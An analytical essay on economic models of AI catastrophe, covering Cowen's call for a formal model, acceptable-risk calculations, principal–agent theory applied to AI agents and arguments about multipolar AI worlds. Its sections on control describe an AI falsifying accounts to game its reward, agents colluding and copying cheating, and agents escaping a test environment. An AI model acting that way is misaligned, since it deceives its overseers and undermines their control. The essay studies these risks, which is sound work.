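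In *Taking AGI literally bananas*, Cunningham (2026) assumes AGI that can do every task any person can, including physical ones, and finds that standard economic models then produce effects without precedent in human history. He expects his economist friends to call the idea obviously wrong and his friends in AI to call it obviously right. The publishing process may reinforce many economists' reluctance to take the assumption seriously, even though their models can evidently handle it. In a comment on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Growiec complains that reviewers hate unfamiliar assumptions and that journal editors prefer to play it safe.

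Byrnes's complaints about capital and labour, equilibrium and GDP therefore mainly concern the habits of some economists. Growth theory allows machines to replace workers completely and equilibria to change over time, and economists have long known that GDP misses things. His complaint about trade applies to most growth models themselves, because they assume secure property and machines without aims. Economists can drop those assumptions, as Ely and Szentes did in their model of machines that copy themselves, but a standard growth model gives them no reason to.

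## The demand for a formal model of AI catastrophe

Standard growth models leave out catastrophe. In May 2023, Tyler Cowen complained on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, that the people who fear an AI catastrophe had not built a formal model of it either. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his remarks ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Cowen had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end. As far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one.

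He compared this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, judge their quality, and check them against data. He wanted a model of the process itself, with explicit assumptions, that could eventually be tested against evidence. He said he was not dismissing the idea of AI catastrophe, only inviting its proponents to "join the discourse of science".

### What a model would add

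The simplest epidemic model shows why economists value formal models. Suppose everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and each infected person at first infects 2.5 others. New cases start to fall once 60% of people are immune, because each infected person then infects only one other (40% of 2.5). A critic can check the arithmetic, object that people do not mix equally, or argue that the 2.5 should be 1.5, which would lower the threshold to 33%. Someone who says only that the virus will spread quickly gives critics much less to check or dispute.

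But the comparison sets a standard that even epidemiology and climate science only partly meet. COVID models were better at describing how the virus spread than at predicting how people would react to it. Climate models do not predict how governments will treat refugees. People who want the odds of a war over Taiwan usually ask experts or run war games. An AI catastrophe would similarly have technical parts, such as how quickly AI's abilities grow, and political parts, such as whether companies would use a system they could not control. Asking for equations is reasonable for the technical parts but much less so for the political ones.

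Some relevant mathematics already existed in 2023, including the theorem about power-seeking, but that theorem does not describe a catastrophe because its model contains no people.

### Three answers to Cowen

One of Cowen's readers pointed to a calculation by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the claims above it being true.

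| Claim | Probability | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
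| This goes on until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small disagreements about each step in such a chain can greatly change the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. The same reader thought a chain was the wrong structure for this problem because it leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

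Critics can use Carlsmith's calculation to see exactly where they disagree with him, but it organises his judgements rather than modelling a mechanism. For example, he reached the 40% for the fifth claim by weighing arguments, not by solving an equation.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, uses a network instead of a chain. Each point in the network is a claim or a quantity, and the links show how they depend on each other. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how the conclusion changes. Some inputs can come from models of a real mechanism, such as estimates of how much computing human-level AI would need. But the later steps, such as whether a badly behaved system could do irreversible damage, still depend on expert judgement. In an online discussion, one commenter doubted that this would satisfy Cowen, arguing that an economist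 would want to see the incentives of the AI companies, regulators, thieves and AIs, and what happens when they all respond to one another.

A model posted on the forum LessWrong comes closer to that. It starts from a textbook economy in which people own goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading begins and take what they own. Suppose it has 10 of the economy's 100 loaves and 10 of its 100 apples. By trading, it might end up with 15 loaves and 5 apples, but by killing everyone else it gets all 100 of each. The post proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone else, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

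The model provides a mechanism, but its assumptions contain nearly everything in dispute. The AI always wants more of every good, and it can kill everyone without losing any resources or risking failure. The economy also has no production, so the AI loses nothing when the bakers die. The post admits that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating, but argues that, given the model, sceptics have to say which assumption they reject. A more useful version would include the resources lost in fighting, the chance of defeat and the value of people's future work. Economists already build models of conflict like this.

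Another reader wrote a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned for a while and then rapidly worse, once they can deceive people faster than people can detect the deception. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems right, because a simulation can show that a story is consistent, but he chose how fast deception and detection improve.

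### How much risk would be worth taking?

Economists have since written several formal models that include AI catastrophe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how averse people are to risk. For an even chance of doubling their income for life, someone with a γ of 1 would risk losing up to half of it. Someone with a γ of 2 would risk at most a third, and someone with a γ of 3 about a quarter.

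Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He assumes that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, based on the values American policymakers use. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the utility of a year of life is then

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 7 if consumption is infinite, which is only a sixth more than today.

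Jones then adds up utility over all future years, counting each year 2% less than the one before. Half of that discount allows for people's ordinary chance of dying. If consumption grows at the rate g, the total is

W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Without AI, growth is 2% and the total is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, growth is 10% and the total is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. If AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ, it is worth using when (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, or when δ is below 4.9%. The table shows the largest acceptable risk in this case and others.

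| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People with a γ close to 1 should accept a one in three chance of extinction for 10% growth. People with a γ of 2 or 3, which Jones considers more realistic, should refuse even infinite wealth if the risk is 10%. Medical progress changes the answer a great deal, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, a risk of more than one in four could be acceptable.

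In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future are more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With much less discounting and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. Few people would accept that bet, and Jones himself notes that, in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute.

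The figures in the table are the risks worth accepting, not estimates of the actual risk, which readers have to supply. In another version of the model, Jones assumes a risk of either 1% or 2% for each year of using AI, values he calls "completely made up". With a γ of 1, society should use AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1%, and not at all if it is 2%. The model also doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone, so it lacks the process Cowen asked for.

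### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

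In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. How much spending can reduce the risk is as uncertain as the risk, but when Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best amount still averages above 8% of GDP. If the risk is below about 0.24% and his other assumptions stay the same, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

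Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say more about how a catastrophe might happen. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They calculate it from four others:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. p₄ is the chance that goals which were right at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Like Carlsmith's chain, the formula organises judgements. Growiec and Prettner say that they know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities and that their own values are only illustrative.

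They do model what happens after a takeover. Suppose people need both food and fresh water, but the AI's goal includes only food. Providing water uses up resources and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI provides none and everyone dies. They also give an economic reason for the takeover itself. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that wait for people to make them, so owners hand over control voluntarily. This is the kind of mechanism economists look for, though it does not show how likely the AI's goal is to be wrong.

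Growiec and Prettner find that people should accept far less risk than in Jones's model. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

Most of the difference comes from how much they assume life is already worth. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 years if γ is 2, and nobody behaves as if it were worth that much. With Jones's figure of six years, the acceptable risk in their model would be about 16% if γ is 1.5 and 8% if γ is 2. Their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on an implausible value of life, though the acceptable risk still falls sharply as people become more averse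 to risk. An error like this is much easier to find in a formula than in an essay, which is a good argument for Cowen's demand.

Growiec and Prettner also point out that the decision to take the gamble will probably fall to a few executives and political leaders, who seem unusually willing to take risks. In Jones's table, lowering risk aversion (γ) from 2 to near 1 raises the acceptable risk about sevenfold.

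In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave the Giblin Lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that extinction differs from even the worst recession or war because humanity cannot recover from it. His formula for social welfare multiplies each future year's utility by a variable that is 1 while humanity survives and 0 in every year after extinction. He also argues that ordinary discount rates make little sense for lives, because at 5% a year Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

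Leigh then asks why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. He treats the risk as rising with dangerous capabilities and falling with defences such as safety research and monitoring. Companies can sell new capabilities, but much of the benefit of better defences goes to their rivals, to other countries and to people not yet born, who cannot vote or pay for protection. Governments get little credit for preventing disasters. This convincingly explains why a real danger would receive too little attention, but Leigh takes his estimates of the danger from others, including the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

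### Does "no model" mean "low risk"?

Leigh thinks uncertainty about the danger is a reason to spend more on safety, because humanity could not learn from extinction and try again. Whether he is right depends partly on how people should choose when they do not know the probabilities. Cowen starts from similar uncertainty but recommends that society press on with AI.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, unlikely. He does not say the risk is zero, and he has funded some alignment research, but he distrusts people who argue themselves into believing that catastrophe is a major concern. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue, because destruction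 is easy to describe and nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will adapt.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax. He then considered three ways to justify Cowen's inference.

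Comparing AI with past cases does little to settle how high the risk is, because the choice of comparison already assumes a picture of AI. One could argue that the risk is low because new inventions have never wiped out humanity, but that assumes something like the economic picture. Alexander answered that one could equally say that more intelligent species have always replaced their predecessors, which assumes the agent picture.

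That extinction is only one of many possible outcomes does not show that it is unlikely, because the number of outcomes depends on how finely one divides them. The aliens might want to trade, to study people or to convert them to a religion, but listing more peaceful possibilities would not make the ship any safer.

Finally, Cowen might mean that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it exists. Alexander compared this with early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had looked properly. He gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, 33%, and asked Cowen for his.

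Alexander is right that uncertainty alone cannot make a risk small. But his own rule for total uncertainty, to give any statement a 50% chance, has a similar flaw. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot all have a 50% chance. He based his 33% on having thought about the question for a long time, not on this rule. Cowen complains that thinking about it for a long time misleads people.

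This complaint has some merit. If an argument has nine independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is 39%. People who hear one plausible step after another rarely do that multiplication. Carlsmith did, and arrived at a probability of catastrophe of about 5%. But a weak argument for catastrophe doesn't show that AI is safe. A detailed story in which AI makes everyone rich also has many steps. History doesn't show that agnosticism leads to optimism, either. Cowen himself links the printing press to the wars of religion, which nobody foresaw.

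How much the lack of a model should reassure people depends on how likely someone would have been to produce one if the danger were real. One participant in the debate asked how anyone could have modelled, ten million years ago, the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two groups lived on different continents, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Consider someone who starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe and thinks a tested model would be missing 99% of the time if there were no real danger and 95% of the time if there were. The lack of a model should lower their estimate only to 9.6%. If they instead think a model would be missing only half the time when the danger is real, their estimate should fall to 5.3%. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for a technology that does not exist yet.

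Cowen has a better argument that does not require the risk to be low. He thinks the world is becoming more dangerous anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that a pause would let China take the lead. He also believes that worried people are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). The right comparison is then between the risks with AI and the risks without it. Suppose humanity faced a 3% chance of extinction without AI, and AI that worked well would remove it. In Jones's example with a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, the largest acceptable risk from AI would rise from 4.9% to 7.7%. Cowen's advice to press on is sound if the actual risk is 1% but reckless if it is 10%, unless AI also makes people live much longer. He calls extinction a "distant possibility", which is too vague to distinguish a 1% risk from a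 10% one.

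## AI as a hired agent: what principal–agent theory says about control

Economists have a detailed theory of what can go wrong when one person acts for another, though they have no standard model of an AI catastrophe. A shop owner (the principal) who hires a manager (the agent) faces a principal–agent problem because it is hard to get the manager to serve the owner's interests when the owner cannot observe everything the manager does. People who use AI agents are in a similar position, so the theory might show how much they stand to lose.

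### An owner, a manager and a hidden choice

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard model, in which the principal sees the result of the agent's work but not the action the agent chose. Suppose a shop earns $100,000 in a good year and $40,000 in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80% if the manager works hard and 40% if she coasts. The effort of working hard is as bad for her as losing $10,000, while coasting takes no effort. The shop earns $88,000 on average if she works hard and $64,000 if she coasts.

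An owner who could watch her would pay 10 for hard work and nothing for coasting, and would keep 78. Since he can't, he has to tie her pay to the shop's earnings, and the contract must meet two conditions:

- Participation: the manager expects to do at least as well as she would by turning down the job, which would leave her with zero.
- Incentive: she expects to do at least as well by working hard as by coasting.

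If the owner pays a bonus b after good years only, the incentive condition is

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

The bonus must therefore be at least 25. The manager then expects to earn 20, which is 10 more than her effort costs her. Economists call this surplus her rent. The owner keeps 68, which is less than 78 but more than the 64 he would get by paying nothing.

The manager earns a rent because the owner can't fine her. If she had to pay him 10 after a bad year, he would need to offer her only 15 after a good one. Her expected pay would then be 10, exactly the cost of her effort. Without fines, competition for the job doesn't remove the rent. A rival might offer to take the job for a bonus of 15, but the owner should refuse, because a bonus that small wouldn't induce the rival to make the effort.

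If the owner could see what the manager did, he would still have to pay her 10 for her effort, but she would earn no rent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem, and that what each side knows also matters.

### Are smarter agents worse?

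In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual catastrophe. He expected machine learning to become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as high profits or few complaints, but much less good at pursuing what people care about. Companies would make money by manipulating customers, and systems that sought influence would spread until people could no longer recover from a breakdown.

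Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a story about agency failure, and that research on agency gave no reason to expect a disaster. He thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Economists have found that agency is harder when agents can hide more, are more unusual or can coordinate more easily, and when results are noisier, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. Hanson imagined a 12-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. He thought people who consider AI a radically different case should show why.

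The shop example supports his claim. Suppose a more talented manager has a 95% chance of a good year if she works hard, and a 40% chance if she coasts. The bonus needed to make her work hard falls to about 18, her rent falls to about 7, and the owner keeps about 80. If her talent also raises the chance to 75% when she coasts, the owner does best to pay no bonus and let her coast, which earns him 85. In both cases, the owner is better off than before.

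But this manager, however intelligent, can only choose between two options. The owner knows both, and the worse one still earns the owner 64. One commenter on *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, suspected that most of the literature has this limitation.

Armstrong pointed out that real child monarchs had often fared badly. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Another commenter objected that Armstrong had picked the failures, and that the useful comparison is how often adult rulers lost their thrones. That is a fair objection to using these cases as evidence about clever advisers, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's main point, which is that agency losses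 stay modest where courts, police or rivals punish betrayal, and that Hanson's argument assumes they could punish an AI.

### Which assumptions carry over

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted several contract theorists and reviewed the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. He said ordinary rents would make AIs collectively richer, and people might be richer too, but they would then have a powerful competitor they might one day fight. Economists don't count the harm from such a fight as an agency rent, just as they wouldn't count an employer's death if an employee saved her wages, bought a gun and shot him. So the literature is compatible with Christiano's scenario, but it can't show whether the later conflict is likely.

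Another difficulty is that most principal–agent models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out some sudden accidents. The economist Daniel Garrett discussed an AI whose owner rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware of a chemical reaction that would do this and indirectly kill everyone. The reward then gives the AI an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists might rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

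Hanson answered that real employers are unaware of many things, so if models that ignore this explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had good reason to build others. His argument is reasonable evidence about ordinary employment but much weaker evidence about agents far more capable than their employers, since Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

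Carlier and Davidson worried less about enforcement because they thought people would promptly stop using AIs if they could not enforce contracts with them. A reader replied that the losses might be small at first and the benefits large, and that an AI might behave well until it no longer had to. The reader seems right, because people put up with unreliable products if they are useful enough.

They worried least about pay, since computing power could take the place of wages. But *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it. Promising a language model more computing power next week has no effect if its training never led it to act on such promises. Models can respond to incentives, at least in games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models played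 both employer and worker. The employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust, and the models behaved more as theory predicts when they deliberated more.

### The same shop with an AI manager

Replacing the manager with an AI at first helps the owner. Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh note that developers can in principle design AI agents that have no reason to shirk. If effort is no burden to the AI and its goal is good years, it works hard without a bonus and earns no rent. The owner keeps the full 88, minus the AI's running costs.

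Now suppose the AI has a third option that the owner has not thought of. It can falsify the accounts so that every year looks good, while leaving him 500 in debt. Its developers could reward only what they could see, so training has taught it to value accounts that show a good year. Each such year is worth 25 to the AI, so falsifying the accounts is worth 25, while honest work is worth 20 on average.

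Audits could change its mind. Let d be the chance that an audit catches the fraud, and F any further penalty, measured by how much the AI minds it. If the owner can also cancel the false result, honest work is better for the AI when

20 > 25(1 − d) − F·d

| What the owner can do after catching the AI | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Cancel the result and impose a penalty worth 40 | More than 8% |
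| Cancel the result only | More than 20% |
| Neither | No chance is high enough |

A human manager might care enough about dismissal and disgrace to belong in the first row. An AI that cares about neither belongs in the second, and one that the owner can't correct or switch off belongs in the third. An AI much better at accounting than its auditors might also keep the chance of detection below 8%.

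Greater ability can also reduce the temptation. If honest work succeeded 99% of the time, a detection rate just above 1% would be enough in the second row. But people tend to give more capable agents harder jobs, so the success rate may not rise.

Several standard results still hold. Paying for a measured result encourages anything that produces the measurement, agents can exploit what principals can't see, and better monitoring helps. The participation condition no longer matters, because nobody asks the AI whether it wants the job. Hanson's reassurance that losses would be modest also fails, because it depended on the owner knowing the manager's options. The AI gains only 5 by cheating, while the owner goes from an average of 88 to a debt of 500, so the agent's rent can greatly understate the damage.

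Contract theorists have a partial remedy for unknown options. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll, which shows that when the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions, paying the agent a fixed share of the proceeds gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the human manager received 1% of the shop's earnings, she could make 0.64 by coasting, so she would choose a secret option only if it brought in at least 64 on average. But this works only if the owner pays her a share of the true earnings, which false accounts conceal. The standard model also leaves out the debt, because it has no outcomes worth less than zero to the principal.

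### Controlling an agent without paying it

An owner who can't influence an AI's goals can still limit what it can do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI adviser's goal is to help or harm. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who doesn't scores −1. Without advice, the doctor does best to treat nobody, which scores 0.

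She then gives the AI a new fact about the patients, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the AI reports this, so she scores 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same people need treatment, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group do and nobody in the smaller group does. This report matches the known total of 40%, so she can't detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs it, and scores −0.6 per patient. Sharing the fact is better than sharing nothing only if she gives the best case more than 60% of the weight.

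She could limit the damage by sharing less. If only a quarter of patients needed treatment and the fact picked out 1% of them, a hostile AI could make her mistreat at most 1% of patients. The limit would restrict a helpful AI just as much. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can make sense with moderate misalignment if the AI knows sufficiently more than the person.

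These results are more useful for AI than most contract theory because they don't require the AI to want money. But they apply only if the limits hold, and no theory of delegation can show whether a particular barrier is strong enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment despite the limits placed on them.

### Contracts that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that gaps like the debt missing from the AI manager's reward are routine and largely unavoidable. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Developers face much the same obstacles when they design rewards.

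Economists have found that a stronger incentive for one task can make an incomplete contract worse. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, a self-driving car rewarded strongly for speed might stop making room for other drivers, so its developers might do better to reward speed less, even though it is easy to measure.

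Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill in what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it. Laws and customs have in effect added a term to her contract, and she knows that if she breaks the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

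"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes building AI that predicts which actions a community would judge wrong and counts those judgements against taking them. A fixed list of rules would not be enough, because a robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes held urgent medical supplies.

Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms, and a current one could easily explain why the worker avoids the vase. Yet the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space in Gray Swan's test behaved much like the robot. The proposal requires an AI to give weight to norms as well as know them. If the AI minds only being blamed, it has a reason to hide what it does, so it should instead mind doing anything people would condemn if they knew about it.

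External penalties are harder to apply to AI. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the legal identities and registration that help courts and trading partners hold people to account. One solution is to register each agent to a person who is liable for it, but few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Another is to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. Seizure would compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if it cared about keeping the assets.

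### Would an AI trust a more powerful successor?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that takes over the world's resources to do it. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that such an AI might choose not to become powerful if that required creating a more powerful agent. If people can't reliably control such an agent, the AI might not be able to either.

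In his model, an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in gaining power. Stronger agents can take whatever they like from weaker ones. If the paperclip AI switched on a power-seeking successor, the successor would take its resources and leave it unable to make paperclips. It therefore doesn't switch one on, and trades with people for its materials. It would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they would lack the power to take its resources.

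The conclusion depends on the successor being certain to turn on its creator. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 1,000 paperclips by trading, or a million with an obedient successor. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips should build the successor if the chance of obedience is above 0.1%.

Gans considers whether a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem by giving its successor the right goal. He doubts it, because the successor could never be sure its job was finished and might keep gathering power just in case. He worries more that a single AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals, which would make the takeover possible again. He leaves open whether AI will work this way. The Fermat team makes this worry more pressing, since an AI that can run 1,000 copies of itself may gain a lot of power without designing a successor with different goals.

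The behavior of AI developers is also a reason to doubt that an AI would hold back from building more powerful systems. Many developers believe they face the control problem Gans describes, but they keep building them because they hope to solve it in time or expect somebody else to build them first. A paperclip AI with rivals might do the same.

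## Competition among many AIs as a protection against domination

Rivals might push a paperclip AI into building dangerous successors, but they might also stop it from taking over. Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2009 that people can live safely among AIs far more capable than themselves, provided there are many such AIs and the same law covers everyone. His argument, which he has spread over several essays, has four premises:

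1. Many AIs of similar ability will exist.
2. Change will be gradual enough that none of them gains a decisive lead.
3. The AIs will need property and law to deal with one another.
4. The rules that protect AIs from one another will also protect people.

Hanson gives the fullest version of this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expects a future of "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply AIs, and competition and liability push them to make AIs that behave well. When an AI misbehaves, its makers and customers usually suffer the consequences. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a company, which seldom threaten the rest of the world. Such a world is multipolar, meaning that it has many powerful actors of similar strength, none of which can dominate the rest.

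In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares living among such AIs to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much care whether the locals share his values, as long as they respect his property. Hanson thinks that if robots keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in the robots' world.

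### How close the leading developers are

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson expects no decisive lead, mainly because new ventures and inventions have consistently been small compared with the world economy. To overpower everyone else, one company's AI would need an extraordinarily powerful innovation that rivals could not copy in time, and it would have to manage its own vast internal organisation. Farming and industry may each have begun with a single key innovation, but in both cases large parts of the world took off together.

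The leading developers were closely matched in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models within about ten days of one another that November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first, second and third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's new model did about as well as Anthropic's at coding, for about half the cost per task. Google had taken first place less than two weeks before Anthropic's release, with a model that only selected customers could use.

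But these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. It is somewhat reassuring that two companies have such models instead of one, and that their tests revealed the problem, as Hanson would expect. Still, outsiders can't tell how much the internal models differ in capability, and a handful of companies is fewer than Hanson has in mind.

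A six-month lead also matters more when growth is faster. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so being six months ahead means being about 2% larger. Hanson expects that with AI, the economy will eventually double every few months. If everyone doubles every three months, a company six months ahead is four times as large as its nearest rival. Such fast growth would make it harder for rivals to stay evenly matched, unless they also caught up faster.

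He would probably answer that a leader still has to buy chips, power and materials. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for writing as if a system's ability to build better systems depended only on what is inside it, when it also depends on what the whole economy can supply. This is a good reason to doubt that one company could outgrow the world in secret, but it is less reassuring about a cyberattack or an engineered disease, for which a small lead in the right skill might be enough.

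### Would AIs need law among themselves?

Property and contracts are useful to people who have different goals and cannot trust one another. Copies of one AI that share a goal may not need them. The agents on the Fermat team, for example, had no reason to charge one another for their work.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) note that even millions of copies of an AGI would be best described as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. They also think the first AGI might crowd out investment in others. A world with a billion running AIs could then have only two or three independent actors.

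AIs from different companies are less alike, but their developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods, so they may share faults. Suppose ten AIs are meant to keep one another in check, and each has a 10% chance of having a fault that would lead it to join an attack on people. The chance that all ten have such a fault is one in ten billion if the faults are independent, but 10% if they always occur together.

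Today's models are somewhere in between. Their cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests differed too much for them to be interchangeable. But Vaid's agents often copied a teammate's cheating, and groups of Claude agents have colluded. This behaviour makes it unsafe to assume that AIs will report one another's misconduct, even though none of those agents was plotting against humanity.

AIs with different goals could also form a coalition against people. Hanson calls this a "grabby" revolution. He accepts that it could happen, with or without AI, and points out that working adults could in principle kill all the retired people and take their savings. He thinks people hold back mainly because they fear punishment and fear that one successful grab would make the next one easier, when they might be the targets.

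This is a serious obstacle for a coalition whose members distrust one another. It is less serious if they are copies with a common goal, or if they can make binding promises, perhaps by letting others inspect and alter their code. How serious it is also depends on where the coalition draws the line between itself and its victims. Workers have a particular reason to protect the retired because they expect to retire themselves, but no AI expects to become human.

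### When law protects some and dispossesses others

A legal system can work well for one group while it takes another group's property. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court held that Native American nations could occupy their land, but that only the federal government could acquire it from them. The ruling made settlers' titles more secure, since no settler could now rely on a rival purchase from a tribe. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government split reservations into private plots and opened much of the remainder to settlers. By 1934, Native Americans' land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. During those years, settlers could still sue one another over contracts and boundaries.

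The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho regards colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies as the closest precedent for the harm AI might do. The comparison is a problem for Hanson because everybody could see which group the rules were for, so settlers did not generally fear that the courts would later treat them the way they had treated the Cherokee.

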